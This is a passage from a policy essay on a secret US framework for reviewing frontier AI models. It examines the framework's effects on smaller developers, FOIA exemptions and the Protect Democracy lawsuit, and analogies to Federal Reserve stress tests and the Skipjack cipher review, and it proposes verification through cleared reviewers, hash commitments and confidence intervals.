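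The framework exempts open-weight models, and people briefed on it told Axios that it expressly disclaims any restriction on them after release. A start-up that publishes its model can therefore skip a review that a closed rival may feel obliged to accept. But The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reports that officials told companies at the same briefing that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. A developer that starts training an open model now cannot be sure the exemption will still exist when the model is ready. If officials narrowed it privately, a developer not invited to their briefings might learn of the change only from the press.

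The reply to the critics is that a voluntary process for a few leading models imposes little on anyone else:

1. The framework covers closed American models at the state of the art, and only a handful of companies make them.
2. A small company with a weaker model has nothing to submit.
3. A company that does reach the state of the art may decline to take part.
4. Secrecy therefore costs most developers nothing, because the rules do not apply to them.

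This argument is persuasive for the many companies that build ordinary products on someone else's model or train small models. It is weaker for a company nearing the frontier, which cannot tell whether its model would count as "state of the art". Kessler's remark also makes it risky to rely on the right to decline. Semafor reports that some in the industry fear companies outside the briefing will stay away because they know too little. If they do, the government will have fewer models to test.

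Smaller companies can also lose out as customers. Suppose officials approve a large security company for two months' early access to Kestrel, but not a small competitor. The large company can use Kestrel to find flaws in its clients' software, while the small one cannot offer the same service or explain to clients why it was left out. Neither company has submitted a model, so the reply does not address this loss. If the criteria for choosing partners were published, the small company would at least know what it had to change.

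So far, there is little evidence of actual disadvantage. These sources describe exclusion and explain how it could do harm, but none identifies a small developer that delayed a launch, lost an investor or abandoned a model because it could not read the framework. The best-documented losses are those of Anthropic and its customers. One customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, suggests that the suspension could also reduce investors' enthusiasm for the company's planned share sale.

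Anthropic's size may still have helped it recover. It had senior technical staff in Washington within two days, and it later promised the government dedicated teams and a significant amount of computing power for joint research. A start-up with 40 employees could hardly offer as much. If access depends on negotiation, a large company can spread the cost over far more revenue. A published rule would let a small company skip at least some of that negotiation.

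Protect Democracy's lawsuit would solve only part of the problem, because the complaint expressly leaves out the classified benchmarks and coverage thresholds. If the group won everything it asked for, a small developer would probably learn how a review runs and how officials choose partners, but it still could not work out on its own whether officials would designate its model.

### The Federal Reserve's stress tests

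Large American banks have made a similar complaint about a test that sets how much capital they need. Capital is the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses. Each year the Federal Reserve imagines a severe recession and estimates how much capital each bank would lose in it. Since 2020 a large bank's main requirement has been

required capital ratio = 4.5% + stress capital buffer + any surcharge for the largest banks.

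The ratio is the bank's capital divided by its risk-weighted assets. The buffer is the fall in that ratio during the imagined recession plus a year of planned dividends, and it cannot be less than 2.5 per cent.

The Federal Reserve published this formula, the recession scenario and each bank's results. It also outlined its models, but withheld the full details of how they estimate losses in a recession. It explained in a 2019 policy notice that a bank that knew every detail could rearrange its business to get a better result without becoming safer. Several banks might also buy the same assets because the models rated them low-risk, and they would all suffer losses together if the models were wrong. The Federal Reserve also feared that banks would copy its models and neglect their own, and so miss risks particular to their business.

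Banking and business groups, including the Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association, sued the Federal Reserve in December 2024. They objected that it was setting binding capital requirements with models and scenarios on which the public had no proper chance to comment, and that the requirements were volatile. Goldman Sachs's capital buffer, for example, fell from a little over 6 per cent after the 2024 test to 3.4 per cent after the 2025 test. For a bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, a fall of 2.8 percentage points would reduce the capital it needs by $14 billion. Such swings also had causes besides the secret models, since the 2025 scenario was milder and a bank's own business changes from year to year.

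In April 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed averaging each bank's stress-test results over two years to reduce volatility. If the results in different years were independent, this would halve the typical yearly change. The Federal Reserve could do this without disclosing anything about its models, so officials can make a test's consequences steadier even if they keep its workings secret.

The Federal Reserve went much further in October 2025. It proposed to publish its models, take comments on important changes to them, and seek comments on each year's scenarios before using them. Michael Barr, one of its governors, voted against the proposal and warned that it would make the tests weaker and easier to game. In February 2026 the Federal Reserve settled that year's scenarios but decided to leave banks' existing buffers in place until 2027 so that it could first consider public comments on the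 models.

Banks have a stronger claim to this information than AI developers do, because they cannot refuse the test and a bad result directly raises the capital they must hold. The Order's process is formally voluntary and imposes no comparable requirement. But the difference is smaller if a developer that declines a review risks an export control letter. Anthropic's suspension cut off every customer's access to the models at once, while a bank that must hold more capital can usually keep operating.

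Even when it kept its models confidential, the Federal Reserve told banks who had to take the test, when it would happen and how the result would affect them. It also let them contest a result. A bank has 15 days to ask for reconsideration, and the Federal Reserve normally answers within 30. Goldman Sachs appealed in 2024 and got its buffer reduced from 6.4 to 6.2 per cent. AI reviewers could offer a similar appeal without revealing their test content, though a developer would find it hard to prove an error in a task it had not seen.

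Timing also protected the Federal Reserve's test. The Fed usually published the scenario in February and applied it to the loans that banks had held on 31 December, so a bank could not improve its result by selling its worst loans after reading the scenario. AI reviewers could likewise take a fixed copy of Kestrel before telling its developer which variation of a range they would use. They would also need to check that the developer later released the same model.

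The October proposal is a poor precedent for publishing AI test content. A bank that has read the models used to test it will still have losses that depend on its loans, whereas an AI model can memorise a task and its solution. The fear of convergence partly applies to AI. If every developer built safeguards around the same published list of dangerous requests, all their models might miss the same unlisted attack. Reviewers could reduce that risk by publishing the broad capability they measure and varying the requests they use to test it.

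## Whether US law allows the criteria to stay secret

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), a federal agency must release requested records unless one of nine exemptions applies. Most exemptions allow officials to withhold a record but do not require it, so officials could publish much of the framework whatever a court decides. The legal dispute is about whether anyone can force them to publish it.

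### The lawsuit over the framework

On 7 August 2026 Protect Democracy sent almost identical FOIA requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. In its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), the group asked for an index justifying anything the agencies withheld and, if officials could not separate the secret parts of a document from the rest, the proportion that was secret. According to Protect Democracy's later complaint, the Cyber Director's office answered on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The Treasury and the export-control bureau missed the deadline for deciding whether to expedite the requests.

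The group sued on 1 September in the federal district court in Washington (*Protect Democracy Project v. Office of the National Cyber Director*) and asked for a preliminary injunction. Its proposed order (Protect Democracy, 2026) would have required the agencies to finish searching by 15 September and hand over the records, with an index of anything withheld, by 30 September. Protect Democracy argued in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) that a later victory would be worth much less, because new models were already going through the review and Congress had to decide by the end of September whether to renew the legal protections for companies that share information about cyber threats.

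The first records arrived within two weeks. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reported that the government had produced 132 pages, nearly all of them redacted. The pages showed little except that Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* says the October refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides. The group's lead lawyer had told Marcus she expected them to agree on "a production schedule". If the agreement covered only dates, officials kept their right to claim exemptions.

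On 30 October they claimed exemptions for all 30 records they had found, which total 60 pages. Bot Mutiny lists the framework, the 28 messages about trusted partners, and a draft executive order on AI security dated 24 May. Officials cite this draft as their record of the legal authority for the framework and for GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws. Protect Democracy had also asked for GOLD EAGLE's terms for companies, but the index lists nothing described that way. No court seems to have ruled on the exemptions by early December.

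### What each exemption could cover

Exemption 1 is the government's strongest ground for withholding the threshold and the test content. It protects properly classified information that an executive order authorises officials to keep secret for national defence or foreign policy. Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classification, lets officials classify information only if it concerns certain subjects, including intelligence methods and the "vulnerabilities or capabilities" of systems that matter to national security. A test of hacking ability could easily fall under these subjects.

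It is harder to justify classifying the framework, because the Order describes only the benchmarking as classified. A passage that states the threshold or explains how reviewers guard an unreleased model might still qualify. A rule on when the 30 days begin would be hard to fit into any of the permitted subjects.

Officials also claim Exemption 1 for the partners' names, which they sent to AI companies in emails and one letter. They can lawfully send classified information only to people with clearance and over secure systems. If they used ordinary email, they either mishandled the names or did not regard them as classified at the time.

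Exemption 3 applies when another statute protects the information. The government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempts "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" that companies share with the government. These are, roughly, descriptions of attacks and weaknesses, and ways of countering them. The Act does not seem to cover most of what has been withheld, because officials wrote the framework themselves and a customer's name does not describe an attack.

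The government has a much stronger statutory basis for withholding the threshold. The National Security Agency Act of 1959 provides that no law requires disclosure of the NSA's functions or of information about its activities, and courts have read the Act broadly. The NSA could probably withhold its threshold under the Act even if officials declassified it. Protect Democracy's suit won't test this because it does not cover the threshold or name the NSA as a defendant.

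Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtained from outside sources. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. An AI company's customer list could meet that test. But the withheld messages also record whom officials approved, and that decision did not come from an outside source. If a company proposed 60 customers and officials approved 40, releasing the 40 names would reveal both the decision and part of the list. Officials could more safely release the criteria they applied or the number they rejected. A partner that had already announced its access would have little confidentiality left to protect.

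Exemption 5 covers memoranda within or between agencies that the government could keep from an opponent in a lawsuit. Officials invoke three privileges under it:

- The deliberative process privilege protects advice and drafts that precede a decision.
- The attorney-client privilege protects confidential legal advice.
- The presidential communications privilege protects confidential advice to the President and his close advisers.

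The May draft is a good candidate for the first. Officials wrote it nine days before Trump signed the Order, and it may contain terms they later dropped. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* notes that earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days with a model, while the final text gives 30. Courts protect drafts partly to keep readers from mistaking abandoned proposals for the rule.

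The presidential privilege is harder to defeat. CBS News' *Justice Department withholds memo on Qatari-donated Air Force One, invoking presidential privilege* describes a separate case over the administration's legal memo on boat strikes, in which a federal judge rejected the attorney-client and deliberative claims this autumn but was still weighing the presidential one. The privilege suits the May draft better than the framework, which officials wrote for AI companies to use. The officials' discussions with those companies make the whole exemption harder to claim. In 2001 the Supreme Court refused to treat letters between the Interior Department and Native American tribes as internal because the tribes were pursuing their own interests, as AI companies are when they comment on their own review.

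The table gives the likely answer for each kind of record.

| Record | Properly classified? | Confidential commercial information? | Internal deliberation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Some passages, perhaps | Only details that a company supplied | Drafts, but probably not the final text |
| Threshold | Probably | No, unless it reveals a company's own results | No, once officials apply it |
| Test content | Almost certainly | Only material that a company supplied | No, once in use |
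| Companies taking part | Hard to justify for a company that has said so publicly | Possibly, if the company keeps it private | No |
| Trusted partners | Possibly, while they hold an unreleased model | Probably, for names from private customer lists | Discussion of candidates, but not the final choice |

### The argument from working law

A document that began as internal advice can lose the protection of Exemption 5 if an agency adopts it. The main precedent is *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975). Sears, a retailer, wanted memoranda in which the top lawyer of the National Labor Relations Board told regional offices whether to pursue complaints of unfair labour practices. The Supreme Court ordered the release of memoranda explaining his decisions not to pursue a complaint, because those decisions were final and ended the case, and the memoranda embodied the agency's "effective law and policy".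 It let the agency withhold memoranda in which he told an office to pursue a complaint, because the Board had yet to decide those cases and the memoranda contained the lawyers' preparation for them.

Lawyers call the rules an agency applies its "working law". An agency can keep its debate about a rule private, but it can't use Exemption 5 to hide the rule it settled on. The framework looks like working law. Officials have finished it, briefed companies on it and told them which partners may receive models. If officials follow the framework when deciding how long to keep Kestrel or who can use it first, the framework is no longer advice.

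The May draft is different because it could not be the rule. A legal opinion behind the draft would become working law only if officials had adopted the opinion's reasoning. The federal appeals court in Washington held in 2014 that the FBI did not have to release a Justice Department opinion on the FBI's powers, because the FBI had never adopted the opinion.

The government could first reply that the framework is voluntary, since the Order rules out mandatory licensing. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* treats this as one of the Order's four notable features. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, but Protect Democracy may not need to prove that. In 1997 the same appeals court made the tax authorities release legal advice that their head office had sent to field staff, although the advice did not formally bind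 the staff. The court looked at whether the documents stated the agency's considered position. A framework can be optional for Kestrel's developer and still set out how officials should treat a developer that opts in.

Officials might also say that the framework is not a rule, comparing it to the opening terms of a contract, which each company can negotiate. This argument would be persuasive if the terms varied and officials had no standard position, but much less so if every company got the same seven pages. The partner approvals resemble the final decisions in *Sears* more closely than the framework does, but officials have withheld them under other exemptions, which the working-law argument does not apply to.

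Unless an exemption applies, FOIA also requires agencies to publish their general rules and policies in the Federal Register and bars them from using an unpublished one against anyone who had no actual notice of it. A start-up that officials left out of the August briefing could rely on this if they later penalised it under the framework. It would first have to show that the framework was the kind of rule the Act covers and that the company had suffered some real harm.

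The government's best reply is that the framework is classified. *Sears* limits Exemption 5 and does not force an agency to release properly classified information. The presidential privilege might also survive *Sears*, although in 2013 a federal judge in Washington rejected that privilege for an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid, which officials had circulated widely as guidance. She objected to governing by "secret law". But if the whole framework is properly classified, Protect Democracy will lose even if a judge agrees that it is working law.

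### What *Milner* ended

Before 2011 the government could also have argued for keeping the criteria secret because developers might game them. Exemption 2 covers records "related solely to the internal personnel rules and practices of an agency". In 1981 the appeals court in Washington extended it to mainly internal documents whose release might help people get round the law, such as a manual on how investigators work. Agencies used this reading, known as "High 2", for 30 years. They could plausibly have used it to withhold a threshold that developers could aim just below.

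*Milner v. Department of the Navy* ended the practice. Glen Milner, who lived near Puget Sound in Washington State, asked the Navy for data and maps showing how far an explosion at its weapons store on Indian Island would reach. The Navy refused, arguing that the information could help an attacker choose a target. The Supreme Court ruled against the Navy by eight votes to one. Justice Elena Kagan reasoned that "personnel" rules concern matters such as hiring, pay and discipline, not explosives. The Court accepted that the Navy might have a good reason for secrecy but would not broaden the exemption to cover the information.

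An agency therefore cannot withhold an AI threshold merely because developers might tune their models to it. The Court left several other options open. Officials can classify the information if it qualifies, or ask Congress for a statute that lets them withhold it. Within a year of *Milner*, Congress had let the Defense Secretary withhold unclassified information about weaknesses in the department's critical infrastructure. A similar law for AI tests could protect the tasks and scoring code without covering the timetable.

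The last exemption that might apply is Exemption 7, which covers records compiled for law enforcement. Part (E) protects investigators' techniques, and guidelines whose release might help people evade the law. Part (F) protects information whose release could endanger someone's life or safety. Cato's *The FBI Built Secret AI “Election” Investigation Rules* shows how the FBI used part (E) in October, when it released most of a set of emails about AI-generated political content but blacked out a sentence listing the "general triggers" for when agents may review such content.

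Officials would find it awkward to make this claim for the voluntary framework. Part (E) requires them to be enforcing a law that somebody might evade, but the administration insists that developers are free to skip the review. The Commerce Department could make the claim more plausibly for export controls, which carry penalties. If officials used the same threshold for both purposes, they might be able to withhold it as an enforcement guideline, but the review would then look less voluntary.

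### Limits on classification

Since the other routes are narrow, the dispute over the framework will probably depend on whether officials classified it properly. Under Executive Order 13526, an official with classification authority must find that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and be able to identify or describe the damage. The expected damage determines the level: "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. Bot Mutiny quotes the letter's phrase as "grave damage", which matches none of these. This may only be loose drafting, but a judge could ask which level officials assigned and when.

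The date of classification matters because an official seemed to call the framework unclassified four days before Protect Democracy asked for it. Officials may classify a document after a FOIA request arrives, but only document by document, and the agency's head, deputy head or designated senior official must take part in the work or direct it. If the framework was already classified on 31 July, officials need only explain the remark, which could have referred to part of the document or been a mistake.

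The classification order also forbids officials to classify information in order to:

- conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error;
- prevent embarrassment to a person, organisation or agency;
- restrain competition;
- prevent or delay the release of information that does not need protection for national security.

Several complaints about the framework correspond to these bans. Protect Democracy suspects that officials lack legal authority for the review, and smaller developers say the secrecy favours their larger rivals. But the bans depend on why officials classified the information. Officials who classified a threshold to keep it from foreign intelligence services would not breach the order, even if OpenAI and Google gained an advantage by learning roughly where it lies. An email proposing to keep the framework from start-ups so that the big companies stayed ahead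 would be good evidence of a breach, but the 132 pages are mostly blank and unlikely to include a readable email of that kind.

Courts rarely question the stated purpose anyway. FOIA puts the burden of justifying secrecy on the agency, but judges give substantial weight to officials' sworn explanations about national security, which need only be logical and plausible. The result was typical in the Electronic Frontier Foundation's suit over software flaws, where the judge let officials keep their remaining redactions.

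The classification order also encourages anyone authorised to hold classified information to challenge its classification if they believe in good faith that it is improper. An engineer at Kestrel's developer who had a clearance and had seen the threshold could ask for an impartial review, then appeal to a panel drawn from several agencies. The order bars retribution, but a company that depends on the same officials for its next review might hesitate to let her try.

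### The duty to release what can be separated

Even if some of the framework is properly classified, officials must release any part that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. The classification order makes this easier by requiring them to mark which portions of a document are classified. It also tells them, where practicable, to put a small amount of classified material in an addendum so that the rest can circulate. The coalition had asked for much the same in its September letter.

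Officials say they cannot separate any releasable text from the rest of the 60 pages. This may be nearly true of the 28 messages, if they contain little besides partners' names. One of them is a Commerce Department letter, possibly the June letter restoring access to Mythos 5, which Axios has already quoted. The claim is hardest to believe for the framework. Its seven pages presumably repeat some of the Order's public terms, such as the 30-day maximum, and it would be surprising if every sentence revealed a threshold, a security measure or a company's secret. The FBI released the text around its secret triggers, although that text did not include the criterion readers most wanted.

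The government could answer that removing the secret parts would leave only scattered, meaningless words, which courts do not make agencies release. It could also invoke the presidential privilege, which, where it applies, can cover a whole document, including the facts in it. The judge does not have to accept either claim on trust, because FOIA allows a court to read disputed records in private.

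## How a secret test can be checked

A judge who reads the framework in private can decide whether officials classified it properly, but not whether the NSA's tests measure hacking ability well. Almost nobody affected by a result will see those tests, so people need another reason to trust it. Reviewers with security clearances could inspect the tests and report on them. Officials could also publish evidence that they had not altered a test to suit a particular model, and enough figures to show how reliable a result is.

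### Cleared reviewers

The Federation of American Scientists published the most specific proposal on 9 October 2026. Under it, the Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres as third-party assessors, and cleared federal officials would make the final decision. The federation compares this to FedRAMP, the government programme in which independent assessors examine cloud computing services and officials decide whether to authorise them. The federation names four candidates with experience of AI and cybersecurity: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

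The NSA Director now both sets the standard and checks models against it, and the proposal would only partly separate the two roles. If the Director still set the threshold and made the determination, a centre that measured Kestrel below the threshold could not stop the Director from designating it. But there would be a written assessment from the centre, and an official who departed from it might have to explain why to anyone with the clearance to ask.

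These centres should be fairly independent of developers. Their agreements with their sponsoring agencies restrict outside work, so they do not depend on fees from the companies whose models they would assess. Their independence from the government is more doubtful. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) describes them as dependent on federal support but run by contractors, and notes that each must have a long-term relationship with its sponsor. People presume this relationship helps a centre give independent and objective advice, but it could also discourage a centre from embarrassing its sponsor. The NSA sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses' centre, so that centre would be checking the work of the agency that funds it.

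A centre with a different sponsor would avoid that problem. An earlier proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, would create a new centre under the Commerce Department to evaluate models, free to recruit from the same pool as industry. It would be independent of the NSA. However, the government would have to build it from scratch, while the four existing centres already have secure facilities and technical staff. The federation relies on those existing resources when it argues that the cost of adding an assessor is manageable.

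The federation also concedes that an assessor would add time, though how much depends on what the assessor does. A centre that repeated the whole measurement after the NSA had finished could easily use up Kestrel's 30 days. If the centre instead inspected the tasks and scoring code before any developer submitted a model, it would cause no delay and would only need to observe the review. But it would have to inspect every new set of tasks, perhaps several times a year at the current rate of progress.

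Congress could check the process without appointing anyone. The Tech Policy Press article objects that the Order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The intelligence committees can still demand classified briefings, which they already get on the NSA's other work. Their members could ask whether the agency had applied the same threshold to every developer, but few have staff who could find a fault in scoring code, and they could not disclose most of what they learned. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reports that some lawmakers attacked the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc" in August.

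The NSA's inspector general, whose staff already have clearances, could audit whether officials followed their own procedure, kept to their timetable and chose trusted partners by consistent criteria. The office is less suited to judging whether a cyber range is realistic. Its independence is also limited because the President can remove inspectors general. Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025, including the Defense Department's.

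Companies will hire auditors under the White House Accord for a different job, but an auditor with a security clearance could also inspect the government's tests. It would then have a conflict of interest, because it would be judging a process that decides what happens to its own client's products. DiMolfetta reported that the NSA has not named the companies in the voluntary programme, so outsiders would find it hard even to look for such conflicts.

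A foreign institute might provide a better second opinion. UK AISI could measure Kestrel on its own private ranges without seeing the NSA's, and if their results differed sharply, one of them would have to explain why. Conner lists it as an open question whether the American framework lets developers share models with foreign governments.

### What the Skipjack reviewers could see

The government has tried cleared review before. In April 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, a device that would encrypt telephone calls but let police with legal authority listen in. The chip scrambled calls with Skipjack, a cipher the NSA had designed and classified as secret. With each call it sent a packet, called the law enforcement access field, containing an encrypted copy of that call's key. Two agents each held half of what the police needed to decrypt that copy.

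Critics asked why anyone should trust Skipjack, a cipher they could not examine. The President promised to show the details to respected outside experts, who would report their findings publicly. NIST invited eleven experts, on condition that they obtain clearances and not reveal how the cipher worked, and six declined.

The other five published their conclusions that July in *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993). They describe two three-day meetings at a supercomputing centre run by the Institute for Defense Analyses, one of the organisations now proposed as an AI assessor. Skipjack's designer explained every feature, and the head of the NSA's own evaluation team described the attempts to break it. Between the meetings, the reviewers ran tests on an NSA supercomputer, and NSA staff helped to program the tests.

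They first considered an attacker who simply tries every key. Skipjack's keys had 80 bits, against 56 for DES, the standard public cipher of the time, so an attacker would have 2²⁴, or about 17 million, times as many keys to try. The reviewers assumed that the cost of computing would halve every 18 months. Each extra bit doubles the work and so buys another 18 months, which gives

24 × 1.5 = 36 years

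before breaking Skipjack would cost as little as breaking DES did in 1993. They also found no significant risk of a shortcut, a method quicker than trying every key. Finally, they concluded that Skipjack's strength did not depend on keeping it secret, though they accepted the government's reasons for doing so. One of these was that publication would let people build devices that used the cipher without giving the police access.

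The reviewers said openly how much they had relied on the NSA. They did not have time to evaluate Skipjack as extensively as the agency had, so they concentrated on reviewing how the agency had designed and evaluated it, and added some tests of their own. Their affiliations were also public, so readers could take into account that one reviewer, David Maher of AT&T, was working on the company's telephone security device, which used the Clipper chip.

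The public could test their verdict once the government declassified Skipjack on 24 June 1998. Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998), in *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-4XOR*, recall that they had written up their first observations by the next day, after several hours of analysis. Skipjack scrambles each block of data in 32 rounds. Biham, Biryukov and Shamir (2005), in *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials*, showed how to recover the key of a 31-round version faster than by trying every key. No one seems to have published a valid attack of this kind on all 32 rounds.

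The panel was right that nobody would find a practical shortcut. But its readers could not have known that the full cipher had only one more round than a version that could be broken in theory. The reviewers, who had a few weeks and the methods of 1993, may not have known either. Public analysts had years and could build on one another's work. A cleared panel can catch a serious error in a secret AI test, but it is less likely to discover how close a sound test is to failing.

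The flaw that embarrassed the government was elsewhere. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) describes finding it as a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories. The NSA gave him sample cards containing a related chip, but no access to classified details, and agreed that he could publish whatever he learned. He wanted to know what stopped someone from using Skipjack while denying the police their copy of the key.

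The receiving chip would not decrypt a call until it had accepted a valid access packet. Blaze altered packets one bit at a time, reused old ones and observed which ones the chip rejected. He worked out that acceptance depended on a 16-bit checksum, a short number calculated from other data to detect errors. A random packet therefore had a 1 in 65,536 (2¹⁶) chance of passing. A user could try random packets until the chip accepted one and then hold an encrypted conversation that the police could not decrypt.

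Blaze circulated his paper in April 1994. NIST replied on 2 June that key escrow had met the government's basic objective of secure communication that still allowed lawful wiretaps. The reply was right about security, since Blaze's method did not help anyone eavesdrop, but much less convincing about wiretaps, because the people most likely to use the method were those the police wanted to wiretap.

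The five reviewers had not overlooked this flaw when they examined the cipher, because it was in another part of the system. NSA staff had briefed them on the access packet, and they wrote that security depended on the whole system. But parts of that system were still being designed, so they postponed judging it until a final report. All three of their published conclusions held up, but anyone who took them to mean that Clipper as a whole was secure would still have been wrong.

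An AI panel with an equally narrow remit could leave the same kind of gap. It might confirm that a range is realistic and its scoring code correct without checking whether Kestrel's filters were on during the test, or whether Kestrel's developer later released the same model. The panel's remit should therefore cover everything from the copy of the model that reviewers receive to the decision they make. Blaze's success is also a reason to let outsiders experiment on the finished product, as he did without seeing any classified documents.

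Review by cleared experts is harder for AI tests than it was for Skipjack. Skipjack did not change between its review in 1993 and 1998, but an AI test becomes too easy within months. The reviewers could also compare Skipjack with DES by their key lengths, while the difficulty of a cyber range has no such simple measure.

### Fixing the test in advance

Even a good panel cannot watch everything, and officials who dislike a result might change the test. For instance, they could bring a favoured developer's model below the threshold by dropping the tasks it had solved. A hash commitment would let others detect such a change without seeing the test.

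A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing even one comma gives a completely different one. With a modern function such as SHA-3, nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its hash or to make two files with the same hash.

Kestrel's reviewers could use it like this:

1. Before Kestrel arrives, they put the tasks, solutions, scoring code and threshold into one file, with a long random number.
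2. They calculate the file's hash and publish it somewhere that fixes the date, such as the Federal Register.
3. They test Kestrel.
4. They show the file to a cleared reviewer, who calculates the hash again. If it matches the published one, nobody has changed the file since that date.
5. When they retire the tasks, they release the file so that anyone can repeat the calculation.

The random number prevents guessing. If officials hashed only the sentence "The threshold is three takeovers in ten attempts", anyone could hash all eleven versions, from no takeovers to ten, and see which one matched. Reviewers could also hash each task separately, with its own random number, which would let them release a retired task and keep the others secret.

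Anthropic has used commitments for a related purpose. When it announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, more than 99 per cent of the software flaws the model had found were still unpatched, so the company could not describe them. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) acknowledged that this made some of their claims hard to verify. They published 15 hashes of reports and working exploits for flaws in software including web browsers, cryptography libraries and a smartphone's lock screen. They promised to replace each hash with the document behind it within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maker.

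The company has since turned this into a public ledger, which contained 7,349 hashes on 2 November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists what goes into each hash, including the project, the flaw's location, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings. Once the period for private disclosure ends, anyone can download the underlying file and check its hash against the ledger. The company does not remove hashes. If it edits a finding, it marks the old entry as withdrawn and adds a new one.

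If an agency copied this system, it would be much harder to change a test unnoticed. But Carlini and colleagues point out that a commitment proves nothing about what is in the files, which "could be empty". A matching hash doesn't show that the test is well designed. It also doesn't show that officials ran the committed test on Kestrel or reported the score truthfully, which somebody can check only by watching the test or examining its records.

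The date also needs outside support. Anthropic (2026) warns on the ledger that the date shown for each commitment comes from its own records and can be earlier than the date it calculated or first listed the hash. The discrepancy may not matter much for a list of software flaws, but in an AI review the commitment is worthless if officials made it after seeing Kestrel's score.

Officials could also commit to several versions of a test and later reveal only the one that suited them. Publishing every hash in advance and stating which model each is for would mostly prevent this. Anthropic's ledger has a similar problem. If the company withdraws an entry before revealing the flaw, the entry shows only a hash and a date, so outsiders can count such entries but cannot tell what was in them.

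A hash also cannot force anyone to release a file. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck examined the ledger about three weeks after its launch in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*. He found ten flaws that had passed Anthropic's 90-day limit and were still unrevealed, with another 168 due to reach it within a month. Anthropic's policy allows extensions, so some of these delays may have been permitted. He also noticed that the ledger omitted the one catalogued flaw that Anthropic had described in April, in the FreeBSD operating system. That flaw was on the November list. An outsider could find the late entries because Anthropic had published both the ledger and its deadlines. If an agency published hashes without a release date, outsiders could not tell whether a release was late.

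### Stating how uncertain a result is

Suppose cleared reviewers approve a test, the hash matches, and officials announce that Kestrel scored 60 per cent against a threshold of 50. The announcement could still mislead, because a model's score on a limited set of tasks is only an estimate of how often it would succeed on tasks of that kind. The Wilson interval is a standard way to show how far off the estimate could be. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* independent tasks, the interval runs between

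[ *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. If evaluators repeated the whole exercise many times with fresh tasks, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the model's true success rate.

| Kestrel's result | Score | 95 per cent interval | Compared with a 50 per cent threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 of 60 independent tasks | 60% | 47–71% | Could be on either side |
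| 144 of 240 independent tasks | 60% | 54–66% | Above |
| 36 of 60 tasks, in 20 groups of three near-copies | 60% | 39–78% | Could be on either side |

With 60 tasks, Kestrel would have to solve 38 (63 per cent) for the whole interval to be above the threshold. With 240, it would have to solve 136 (57 per cent). In the last row, Kestrel either solves all three near-copies of a task or fails all three, so the evidence is equivalent to 12 successes in 20. Hacking tests can easily have this problem, for example when several tasks use the same program or the same type of flaw.

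Ten attempts at a single range are even weaker evidence. Kestrel took over the network in four of them, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 17 to 69 per cent, and the result applies only to that network.

If the interval includes the threshold, the result doesn't determine what officials should do. They could designate Kestrel anyway, on the grounds that missing a dangerous model is worse than restricting a safe one, or they could test it again. Either rule is defensible if they choose it before the test, but choosing it afterwards means they can favour a developer without changing the test.

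More tasks narrow the interval but require more computing. Under UK AISI's limits, 240 attempts could use 600 million tokens on its shorter tasks and 24 billion on its ranges.

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it claimed that the model had found thousands of severe flaws. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that this claim relied on only 198 manual reviews. Carlini and colleagues reported that outside experts gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89 per cent of those reviews. If the sample were random, the 95 per cent confidence interval would be fairly narrow, at about 84 to 93 per cent. A bigger weakness than the sample's size is that it was probably not random, because the company was sending the flaws that looked most severe to the experts first.

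By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2 per cent as real, according to Anthropic. But Garrity notes that the company had by then acknowledged that its models rated flaws as more severe than the outside reviewers did. An interval accounts only for chance in choosing the sample, so it would not reveal a biased sample, faulty tasks or a model that had seen the answers.

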